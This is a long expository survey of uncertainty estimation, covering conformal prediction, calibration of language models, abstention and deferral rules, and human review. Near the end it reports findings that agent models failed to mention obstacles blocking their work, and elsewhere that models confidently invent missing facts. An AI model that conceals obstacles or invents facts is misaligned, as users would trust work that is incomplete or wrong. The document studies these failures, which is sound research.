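Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, can be added to almost any model. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error allowance, it works as follows:

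1. Train the model, then take 99 cases with known outcomes that it did not learn from.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true label fits the model's prediction. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible label and output each label that scores no higher than the cutoff.

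Suppose the cutoff is 0.80. For a new patient the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.55, heart failure 0.30, cancer 0.10 and everything else 0.05. The nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the output is "pneumonia or heart failure".

The 90th score is the right cutoff if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label brings the total to 100, and that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the output includes the true label. Ties can only raise this chance. For n calibration cases and an error allowance α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

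The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with at least 90% probability, averaged over random draws of both the calibration cases and the new case. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will produce large sets. The guarantee does not mean that any particular patient has a 90% chance of a correct set, and an unlucky draw of 99 calibration cases can give a cutoff whose sets contain the true label for fewer than 90% of later patients.

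The guarantee also does not apply to each group separately. If 80% of patients belong to a group with 95% coverage and 20% to a group with 70% coverage, the average is 90%. A hospital can give each group its own guarantee by calibrating separately, but each group then needs its own calibration cases. With a 10% allowance for error, each group needs at least nine cases, and with exactly nine, the cutoff is the largest of their scores.

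### When new cases differ from old ones

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those used to build or calibrate it. A change in the mix of people is enough to cause this. If the two groups of patients above become equally common, average coverage falls from 90% to 82.5%, even though nothing has changed within either group. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure and proposes giving more weight to calibration cases from the groups that have become more common.

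Coverage can fall much further. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020 and aimed for 90% coverage. On other records from the calibration period, coverage was between 84% and 100%. On records from after July 2020, it ranged from 12% to 100%. Coverage fell by more than 70 percentage points on three tasks and barely fell on one.

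Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, so they could not show which models would fail. The worst failures occurred when a model's predictions depended mostly on one feature whose old values, such as transaction numbers, hardly ever appeared again. But one model that relied heavily on a single feature kept its coverage, so treating such reliance as a warning sign also produces false alarms.

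The coverage a shift can destroy has a mathematical limit, which *C-GRPO* (2026) expresses using total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. If the distance is 0.2, the 90% method with 99 calibration cases still covers at least 69% of new cases. Using this limit requires estimating the distance, which is hard without plenty of data from the new conditions.

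The available repairs make different demands:

- **Reweighting** gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) learns the weights from new cases without known outcomes. As with loan records, reweighting cannot help with kinds of case that are missing altogether.
- **Pseudo-labels** treat the model's guesses about new cases as if they were outcomes, with an allowance for mistakes. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recovered some of the lost coverage on image tasks this way, at the price of larger sets.
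- **Adaptive methods** loosen the cutoff after misses and tighten it after successes. Lee found that this restored coverage, but that the sets became much less informative.
- **Retraining** on newer data raised coverage by 19 points in Lee's study, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Adaptive methods and retraining need outcomes to be known quickly. A delivery company learns within days whether a parcel arrived on time, but a bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays.

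### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

An institution would like to know whether a case is uncertain because information is missing (epistemic uncertainty) or because the outcome is unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty). Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this distinction is not reliable enough to settle the question. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one certain that the answer is yes and the other certain that it is no. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined by how many plausible models remain.

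Researchers also disagree about how to define aleatoric uncertainty. A richer model can explain some of what a simpler one treats as noise, so they dispute whether the simpler model's extra error counts as irreducible. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If the two estimates rank cases in almost the same order, an institution cannot use them to identify which cases need more information.

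Wizgall and colleagues tested the separation more directly. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets but generated the outcomes themselves, using known functions and known noise, so they could calculate the true amount of each kind of uncertainty. The rank correlation between estimate and truth ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric. The true amounts of the two kinds had a correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible functions, so the estimates should be somewhat correlated too. On that definition, the correlation between the estimates exceeded the true correlation by no more than 0.15 for nearly every method. The excess was larger when epistemic uncertainty also included the error of the model's own prediction.

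*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports that its epistemic estimates were higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, while its aleatoric estimates were nearly the same for both. But *probly* (2026) found that which method appears to estimate epistemic uncertainty best depends on the measure the tester chooses.

These results are compatible because they come from different tasks. Wizgall and colleagues predicted numbers from tables of data, while the near-perfect correlation that Kirchhof and colleagues reproduce came from an ensemble of image classifiers. The two estimates seem to carry some separate information in some settings, but an institution should not assume that they do in its own.

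*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes asking instead how much a particular piece of new data is expected to reduce the uncertainty. This is more practical for a loan officer, who can ask whether Ben's foreign bank statements would change the estimate without deciding which kind of uncertainty they address.

### Confidence in language models

Researchers use four main signals to estimate whether a particular statement in a language model's free text is true. They can ask the model to state its confidence, or calculate the probability it gave to the words, or "tokens", of its answer. They can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree in meaning, or use a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against treating these signals as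 interchangeable and notes that most users see only the text.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three of the signals on five small Qwen2.5 models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. The table covers 842 questions for which all three signals were available. Resolution measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better. Lower is better in the other two columns.

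| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement across ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best expected calibration error (ECE) and the worst Brier score. After recalibration, it mostly stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, so it was accurate on average but gave little indication of whether an individual answer was correct.

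Stated confidence also changed with the form of the question. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, a verbal label, or a decision to answer or pass, the three measures barely correlated. In about 13,000 of 15,000 cases, the model gave a number of 90 or more. Yet it passed in 27% of those cases when a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. With those stakes, answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that was truly 90% sure would have answered.

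Token probabilities have a similar problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers' average token probability rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them. In eight of 20 combinations of model and data set, this change alone reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

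Agreement across answers fails to reveal an error when a model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared agreement with a probe trained to predict correctness. On general-knowledge questions, agreement separated right from wrong answers better for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.88 against 0.81), but the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Many of the Qwen model's wrong answers showed no disagreement. Combining the two signals generally worked better than agreement alone, though not reliably on a set of difficult medical questions. Measuring agreement also takes more computation than producing the answer itself, according to *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026).

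*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for probes, from tests on models that forecast real events. On 3,020 forecasts by a model built by one of the companies behind the study, a probe reduced the ECE from 0.093 for stated confidence to 0.044. On another company's GLM-4.7-Flash, it reduced the ECE from 0.287 to 0.054. The advantage was smaller on questions from an unfamiliar news source, where the first model's ECE was 0.140 with the probe and 0.178 without it. On mathematics problems, a model with special calibration training did slightly better with recalibrated stated confidence than with the probe. Probes also require access to the network's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

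Training can make calibration worse or better. Sarfati and colleagues explain that a model rewarded only for right answers loses no more for a confident error than for a cautious guess. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested extra training to improve calibration. With a method that combined stated confidence and agreement, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. The improved model was still slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions than the original was on familiar ones.

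### How well calibrated are current models?

The best models are now about as well calibrated as a careful person on some tests, but models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them impossible to answer without having seen a particular place or object. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

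Language models are more overconfident on harder tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on gaps in mathematical proofs for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and much larger errors for other models.

Sánchez tested newer models on document searches. When irrelevant documents were present, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those 118 answers averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Its ECE over all 123 answers was about 19 points, nearly twice Fable 5's. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of at least 80%. That share falls to about half under a revised scoring, which corrects for right answers that the original grader had marked wrong. The test had only 41 different questions,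 so the exact figures are uncertain, but confident errors were common under every scoring Sánchez tried.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Every method in this section relies on an assumption about future cases to estimate error. A calibration curve assumes that past frequencies will continue, an ensemble assumes that at least some of its members are roughly right, and conformal prediction assumes that the cases are exchangeable. If the assumption fails, the estimate can be wrong without visible signs. In Lee's study, the models that failed worst made more decisive predictions after the shift, even as they became less accurate.

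Wizgall and colleagues found the same limit under controlled conditions. The true risk of error had two epistemic parts: the range of functions that the data left open, and the model's bias, which is the distance between its prediction and the centre of that range. Every method tracked the first part better than the two combined. The estimates reflected the range but largely missed the bias.

A second model trained to predict the first model's errors has the same problem, because it also learns from a limited set of cases. Sarfati and colleagues' probe, for example, was less well calibrated on an unfamiliar news source. The only independent check is to compare the estimates with outcomes, and some outcomes arrive late, rarely or never. A bank can check its stated probabilities against repayments every few months, but it cannot do this for the applicants it refuses. The maker of a system meant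 to prevent rare disasters may have too few disasters to check against.

A high uncertainty estimate is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a case, but a low one is trustworthy only if someone has recently checked such estimates against the outcomes of similar cases.

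## When should an algorithm decline to decide?

A confidence estimate is useful only if the system acts differently when confidence is low. The simplest cautious response is abstention, declining to give a decision or answer. If the system also passes the case to a person or another system, this is called deferral. The confidence level below which a system should abstain or defer depends on the drawbacks of each.

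### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from research on pattern recognition, where Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans. A wrong reading costs 1, a right reading costs nothing, and passing a scan to a radiologist always costs 0.2. If the software's confidence in its best reading is c, that reading is wrong with probability 1 − c, so giving it costs 1 − c on average. Deferral is cheaper when

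1 − c > 0.2, which means c < 0.8.

More generally, if a deferral is d times as bad as an error, the software should defer whenever its confidence is below 1 − d. When there are only two possible readings, the more likely one always has a probability of at least one half, so the software should never defer if a deferral is more than half as bad as an error.

A lender needs two thresholds because its two errors have different costs. The bank from the earlier examples gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 9 on a default. Suppose asking a loan officer costs 0.2 and the officer always decides correctly. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is worth 10p − 9, refusing is worth 0, and deferring is worth p − 0.2. The bank should then refuse applicants below 0.2, lend to those above about 0.98, and send everyone else to the officer, including Anna and Ben at 0.93. The middle band is this wide only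 because the example assumes the officer never makes mistakes.

Chow's rule also assumes that the confidence figures are accurate. In the document-search test from the previous section, GPT-5.6-sol reported an average confidence of 98% for most of its answers, but only 81% of those answers were right. If the penalty for deferring were 0.1, the rule would let the model give nearly all of them, although their true accuracy was low enough that it should have deferred.

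### Coverage and error

A selective classifier is a system that answers only when it is confident enough. Researchers measure its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. The table shows this for 1,000 invented scans. The software has a confidence of 0.98 on 400 of them, 0.90 on 300, 0.75 on 200 and 0.55 on 100, and it is perfectly calibrated.

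| Defer below | Coverage | Errors by the software | Error rate on decided cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 133 | 13.3% | 133 |
| 0.60 | 90% | 88 | 9.8% | 108 |
| 0.80 | 70% | 38 | 5.4% | 98 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 128 |

The total, which counts 1 for each error and 0.2 for each deferral, is lowest at Chow's threshold of 0.8. The strictest setting has by far the lowest error rate, but its total is almost as high as that of never deferring, because radiologists have to check 300 scans that the software would have read correctly nine times out of ten.

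Many institutions have a fixed number of staff and have not agreed how many deferrals are worth making to prevent one error. A hospital whose radiologists can check only 100 of these scans would have to use the 0.60 threshold. The table can still help it decide whether to hire more radiologists. Checking the next 200 scans would prevent 50 errors by the software, or one for every four scans checked.

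### Learning to defer

A fixed deferral cost of 0.2 has to cover both the radiologist's time and mistakes, for example 0.05 for time and 0.15 for a 15% error rate. But people make more mistakes on some cases than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanoma without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor, who may be even worse at detecting it. If the doctor is wrong in 40% of such cases, a deferral costs 0.45, and the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.55.

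Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer". The developer trains the model on records that include the human's decisions and the true outcomes, so that it learns where the human tends to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every decision. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that if the human's time is not counted as a loss and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer whenever the human is at least as likely to be right as the model.

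Mozannar and Sontag's training method adds one extra output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. For each training case, the method raises the score of the true label and, if the human got the case right, also raises the score of "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the highest score in cases where the human is more likely than the model to be right. Training the classifier and the "defer" output together also lets a small model concentrate on cases that the human finds difficult. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew only five of the ten categories, the combined accuracy of model and expert was 70%, compared with 62% for a method that estimated each one's confidence separately and picked the higher.

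Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human annotator from labels that crowdworkers had given to small photographs. The simulated annotator was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the model labeled 52% of the images itself, and the whole system's accuracy rose to 96.3%. With separate confidence estimates, the model labeled 79% of the images, but the system's accuracy was 95.1%, about the same as the annotator's alone. The second system needs much less human work, so at these settings it is the better choice if a deferral is more than about 4% as bad as an error.

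Using data on criminal defendants and hospital patients, Madras and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who was less accurate overall than the model. This decision-maker had some extra information but was unreliable about one group, such as younger defendants. The model learned to defer less often on that group. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. Both papers relied mainly on simulated experts, whose weaknesses stayed the same between training and testing. A real doctor may learn, get tired or leave, and what the model learned about the doctor then goes out of date.

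### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking a question or pointing out that a request makes no sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage abstaining. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

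Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that scoring, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average, and "I don't know" is worth 0. A model that always guesses will score higher than one with the same knowledge that abstains when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave some credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a false statement.

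They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With confidence p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If the target is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain and score 0. At 80% confidence, answering is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. This is Chow's rule in another form, since a target of 0.8 gives the same threshold as a deferral cost of 0.2.

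Kalai and colleagues want the major benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because developers who compete on those benchmarks have little reason to care about a separate test of honesty. They also want the target to be explicit. If the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and which model scores best will depend on the penalty chosen.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not prove that benchmark scoring makes models guess. A better scoring rule would not be enough by itself, since a model that misjudges its own confidence will still abstain on the wrong questions. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, whether they concern a birthday or the dose of a drug. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the harm of an error depends on who is asking and why.

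### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise questions they should not answer directly. It combined 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 such questions, along with answerable ones. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others lack a necessary fact. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not state the dog's weight. Another language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and it was right in 88% of the cases that people checked.

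The 20 models came from the generation of GPT-4o and o1. Their results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger versions of the same model were hardly any better at abstaining, although size usually improves accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models worse at abstaining. On average, they abstained on 24% fewer of the questions that called for it than the ordinary models they were built from. This happened even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or made it worse. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the model often invented one. In other cases it expressed doubt in its written reasoning but not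 in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to use it to abstain.

These results support Kalai and colleagues' explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu models saved at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the developers trained the model on example responses and human preferences, then fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check as correct. The drop fits the idea that rewarding only right answers teaches models to guess. But the evidence comes from a few open models, and o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort.

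### Tests in 2026

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, they tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model was worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reverse was true of the versions without reasoning training.

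All the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people whose answers the researchers analysed. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", while the models had to write a free response. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued anyway.

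Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore changed the training reward to favour the right outcome and penalise reasoning that continued after the model had established whether crucial information was missing. On four small models, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer ordinary questions. The test questions were new to the models but came from the same two collections as the training questions, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question.

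Robots have the same problem with physical instructions. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, paired 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck, or "Put the keyboard inside the cup". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for controlling robots, abstained on 16.5%. Better prompting raised its rate to 93.6% and GPT 5.4 Mini's to 88.6%. Such large gains suggest that the models could already recognise many of these situations but complied by default. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more reliably when the prompt listed the situations that call for it.

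A system's accuracy at a task is a poor guide to whether it will decline to act when it should. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested small models that can call software tools. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar accuracies, 0.545 and 0.555. But when none of the available tools fitted the request, Llama did not call one in 79% of cases, compared with only 46% for Mistral.

None of these tests covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, but OpenAI has published a related finding about its own. An agent that cannot finish a job should report what stopped it so that a person can step in. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked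 their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

An unreported obstacle can be worse than a wrong answer to a quiz question, because the user may believe the work is complete and build on it. Pass-or-fail scoring may contribute, since an agent that reports a missing file gets the same mark as one that hides its failure. OpenAI's result shows that a newer model can behave better in general and still be worse at admitting that it is stuck, but it does not establish that scoring is the cause.

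### Who benefits from abstention?

Abstention can raise average accuracy and still leave some people worse off. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested selective classifiers on five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often. For the group with the lowest accuracy, accuracy rose less than for the other groups, rose inconsistently or fell.

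On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the classifier's accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy, because the model may be most confident when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 patients in some group right. It is confident about 10 of those 40 and about 30 of the patients it gets wrong. It is unsure about the other 60 and gets half of them right. If it abstains on those 60, its accuracy drops from 40% to 25%, since it is right about only 10 of the remaining 40.

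Misleading patterns in the training data can produce this kind of confident error. One of Jones and colleagues' tasks was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may still be untreated.

Passing cases to a fair human does not always make a system fairer. Mozannar and Sontag studied a classifier that detects hateful or offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English more often than other harmless tweets, and the gap between the two rates was 0.226. They added a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet and had a gap of only 0.03. When the system deferred to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap grew to 0.449. With another expert, who made more errors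 on tweets that were not in African-American English, the gap fell to 0.151. An institution therefore has to test the software and staff together, because testing them separately can give the wrong idea of how fair the combined system is.

The most successful remedy in Jones and colleagues' study was to make the model's accuracy more equal across groups before adding abstention. They trained it with group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group. Abstention then raised accuracy for the worst group on all five data sets, although small gaps remained on two. The developer must know which group each training example belongs to, so the method cannot protect a group that nobody has labelled. Jones and colleagues say it is "not a silver bullet" because it needs these group labels.

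A system can also use different confidence thresholds for different groups, as Madras and colleagues did in some experiments. This requires data on each person's group at the time of the decision. The approach also fails when confidence is misleading within the group, as in the example of the 100 patients, where a stricter threshold removes three quarters of the correct readings but only half of the wrong ones.

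Even if a model were equally accurate for every group, it could make some groups wait more often for a decision. For example, if a bank's model has low confidence in its predictions for most applicants who immigrated recently, it may decide correctly on the few it does decide and send the rest to a queue. Jones and colleagues did not measure the cost of abstention or how fairly it was distributed, and they recommend studying both.

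### Abstaining too often

A system that never answers makes no errors, so a test that contains only cases calling for abstention will reward useless systems. All 6,069 of Yeke and colleagues' instructions called for abstention, so the 93.6% abstention rate does not measure how often the same prompt would make a robot refuse a sensible order. Scoring errors can also make a model look cautious. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one model appeared to hold back correctly in 97.5% of cases because the scoring program could not read the format of its tool calls and counted them as no call.

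AbstentionBench includes answerable questions. When the models it tested abstained, they were generally right to do so, and the prompt that encouraged abstention did not make their abstentions much less accurate. Answering too readily was a bigger problem for those models than abstaining too readily. That could change if developers start to reward abstention heavily.

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 85% confident on each of 100 questions. If it must be at least 90% confident to answer, it will abstain on all of them, and users will lose about 85 right answers to avoid about 15 wrong ones. Abstaining makes sense only if a wrong answer does more than about six times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of drug doses, but is rarely true of film recommendations. One level of caution for every use will therefore be too low for some users and too high for others.

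Whether a system should abstain also depends on what happens next. A robot that stops to ask which block to move loses a few seconds, and a chatbot that asks for the dog's weight can give the right dose a moment later. But if a bank's system declines to decide and no loan officer is available, the applicant still has no loan, just as if the application had been denied. The bank should therefore count the delay as a possible wrongful denial when it sets the penalty for deferring.

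## Does passing uncertain cases to a person make decisions safer?

Passing a case to a person makes a decision safer only if the person corrects more mistakes than they add. Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 90 of every 100 patients, and a doctor reviews every diagnosis. The doctor can correct up to 10 wrong diagnoses but may also overturn some of the 90 right ones. If all errors are equally bad, the review helps only when the doctor is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis as a right one.

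Now suppose the system passes on only the cases it is unsure about, and is right in 60% of those. The doctor then needs to be only one and a half times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Passing on only uncertain cases therefore makes the doctor's task much easier, but the doctor still needs the time, information and practice to judge them independently.

### Automation bias

People who work with a machine often accept its output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. According to MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI*, earlier studies found that intensive care doctors deferred to AI systems they considered reliable even when their own intuition disagreed. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI* adds that radiologists have followed incorrect suggestions despite contrary evidence in the image. A legal duty to keep a human in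 charge would not have prevented these errors, because a human was already in charge.

Doctors can also make too little use of a model. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes a trial in which Pakistani researchers gave 58 doctors six written cases. Doctors who could use a language model averaged 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. But the model alone did better than the doctors who used it, who may have rejected good advice or asked it the wrong questions. In about a third of cases, the doctors with the model did better than the model alone, so their judgement sometimes helped. A general warning to trust the model less could have made the results worse in the other cases.

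### How BODHI decides when to ask for help

*Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026, PLOS Digital Health) describes BODHI, a framework designed to make medical AI systems show doctors which answers need checking. The paper argues that keeping a person in the loop is not enough to catch a system's errors, because users often stop paying close attention to a system that seems competent.

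In one design, the system's response depends on how complex a case is and how much harm a mistake could do. It answers simple, low-stakes cases with few prompts. If a case is complex, it asks questions, for example about missing history. It refers high-stakes cases to a person, even if they look straightforward. When a case is both complex and high-stakes, it asks questions and refers the case.

One component, the Epistemic Virtue Score, checks whether the system's confidence fits the uncertainty and complexity of the case. When confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system can pause and report the mismatch. It can then request a test or a detail from the patient's history that would settle the question, or recommend a specialist. MIT News explains the purpose of the score but gives no formula or cut-off.

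The version that the team tested uses the model's confidence in place of the stakes. The project's website, *BODHI Framework*, shows a grid with four responses:

| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is confident** | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| **Model is unsure** | Ask for clarification and review | Escalate to a human expert |

This change could matter a great deal because the first design would send a decision about a potentially lethal drug to a person regardless of the software's confidence, while the grid lets a model proceed when it is confident about a simple case. The tested version also instructs the model to check for "red flags" that require escalation, but this works only if the model detects them.

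The team built the tested version from prompts, so developers can add it to an existing model without retraining. According to The Brighter Side of News, the model works in two passes. In the first, it classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, identifies missing information, writes one or two questions and looks for red flags. In the second, it writes its reply to the doctor, using the response the grid prescribes. The weak point is the uncertainty estimate, because a model that underestimates its uncertainty will proceed when it should ask.

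### What the test of BODHI measured

Arslan and colleagues (2026) reported the test in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, published in BMJ Health & Care Informatics. They ran two small OpenAI models five times on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations.

| Model | Asked a clarifying question, without BODHI | With BODHI | Overall score, without BODHI | With BODHI |
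|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.8% | 97.3% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

In a Korea Times column, *When humility becomes code*, Choi (2026) wrote that GPT-4o-mini paused in 735 of 1,000 clinical cases. The 73.5% rate is correct, but the model answered only 200 cases, five times each, and paused in 735 of those 1,000 responses.

The test does not show that the models' diagnoses became more accurate. The overall score rates the whole response, so it can rise because a model asks better questions, even if its medical judgement stays the same. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking questions to asking them in most responses, but its score hardly rose. Both models also scored about 12 points lower on communication. The researchers attribute this to a benchmark that rewards confident statements. That may explain part of the drop, but a busy doctor does need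 a clear reply.

Switching to a stronger model can make a bigger difference than using BODHI. On the same benchmark, OpenAI reported a score of 0.0 for GPT-4o and 46.2 for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. This comparison is rough because Arslan and colleagues used only 200 cases.

The study's effect sizes are easy to misread. It uses Cohen's d, which divides an average difference by a standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Arslan and colleagues report 11.56 for GPT-4.1-mini's gain of 16.6 points, which implies a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points. That looks like the variation between repeated runs, since scores for individual cases would normally vary far more. The figure is good evidence that another run would give a similar average, but weak evidence of how many cases improved.

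No patients or clinicians took part, so the study could not measure medical outcomes. Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's developers, told Managed Healthcare Executive that the next step is to try the framework with clinicians in real workflows.

### Acting on displayed uncertainty

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues illustrate their aim with a fictional system that examines a 78-year-old's chest X-ray. It gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, with a range of 61% to 83%, and a warning that its training data came mostly from younger patients. If the doctor would treat the patient at any probability above 50%, the range doesn't affect the decision. If treatment is risky and the doctor would want at least 70%, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, and another test may be worthwhile.

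The warning about age may be more useful than the range. It gives the doctor a reason to doubt the whole estimate, including the range, which could be too narrow for older patients.

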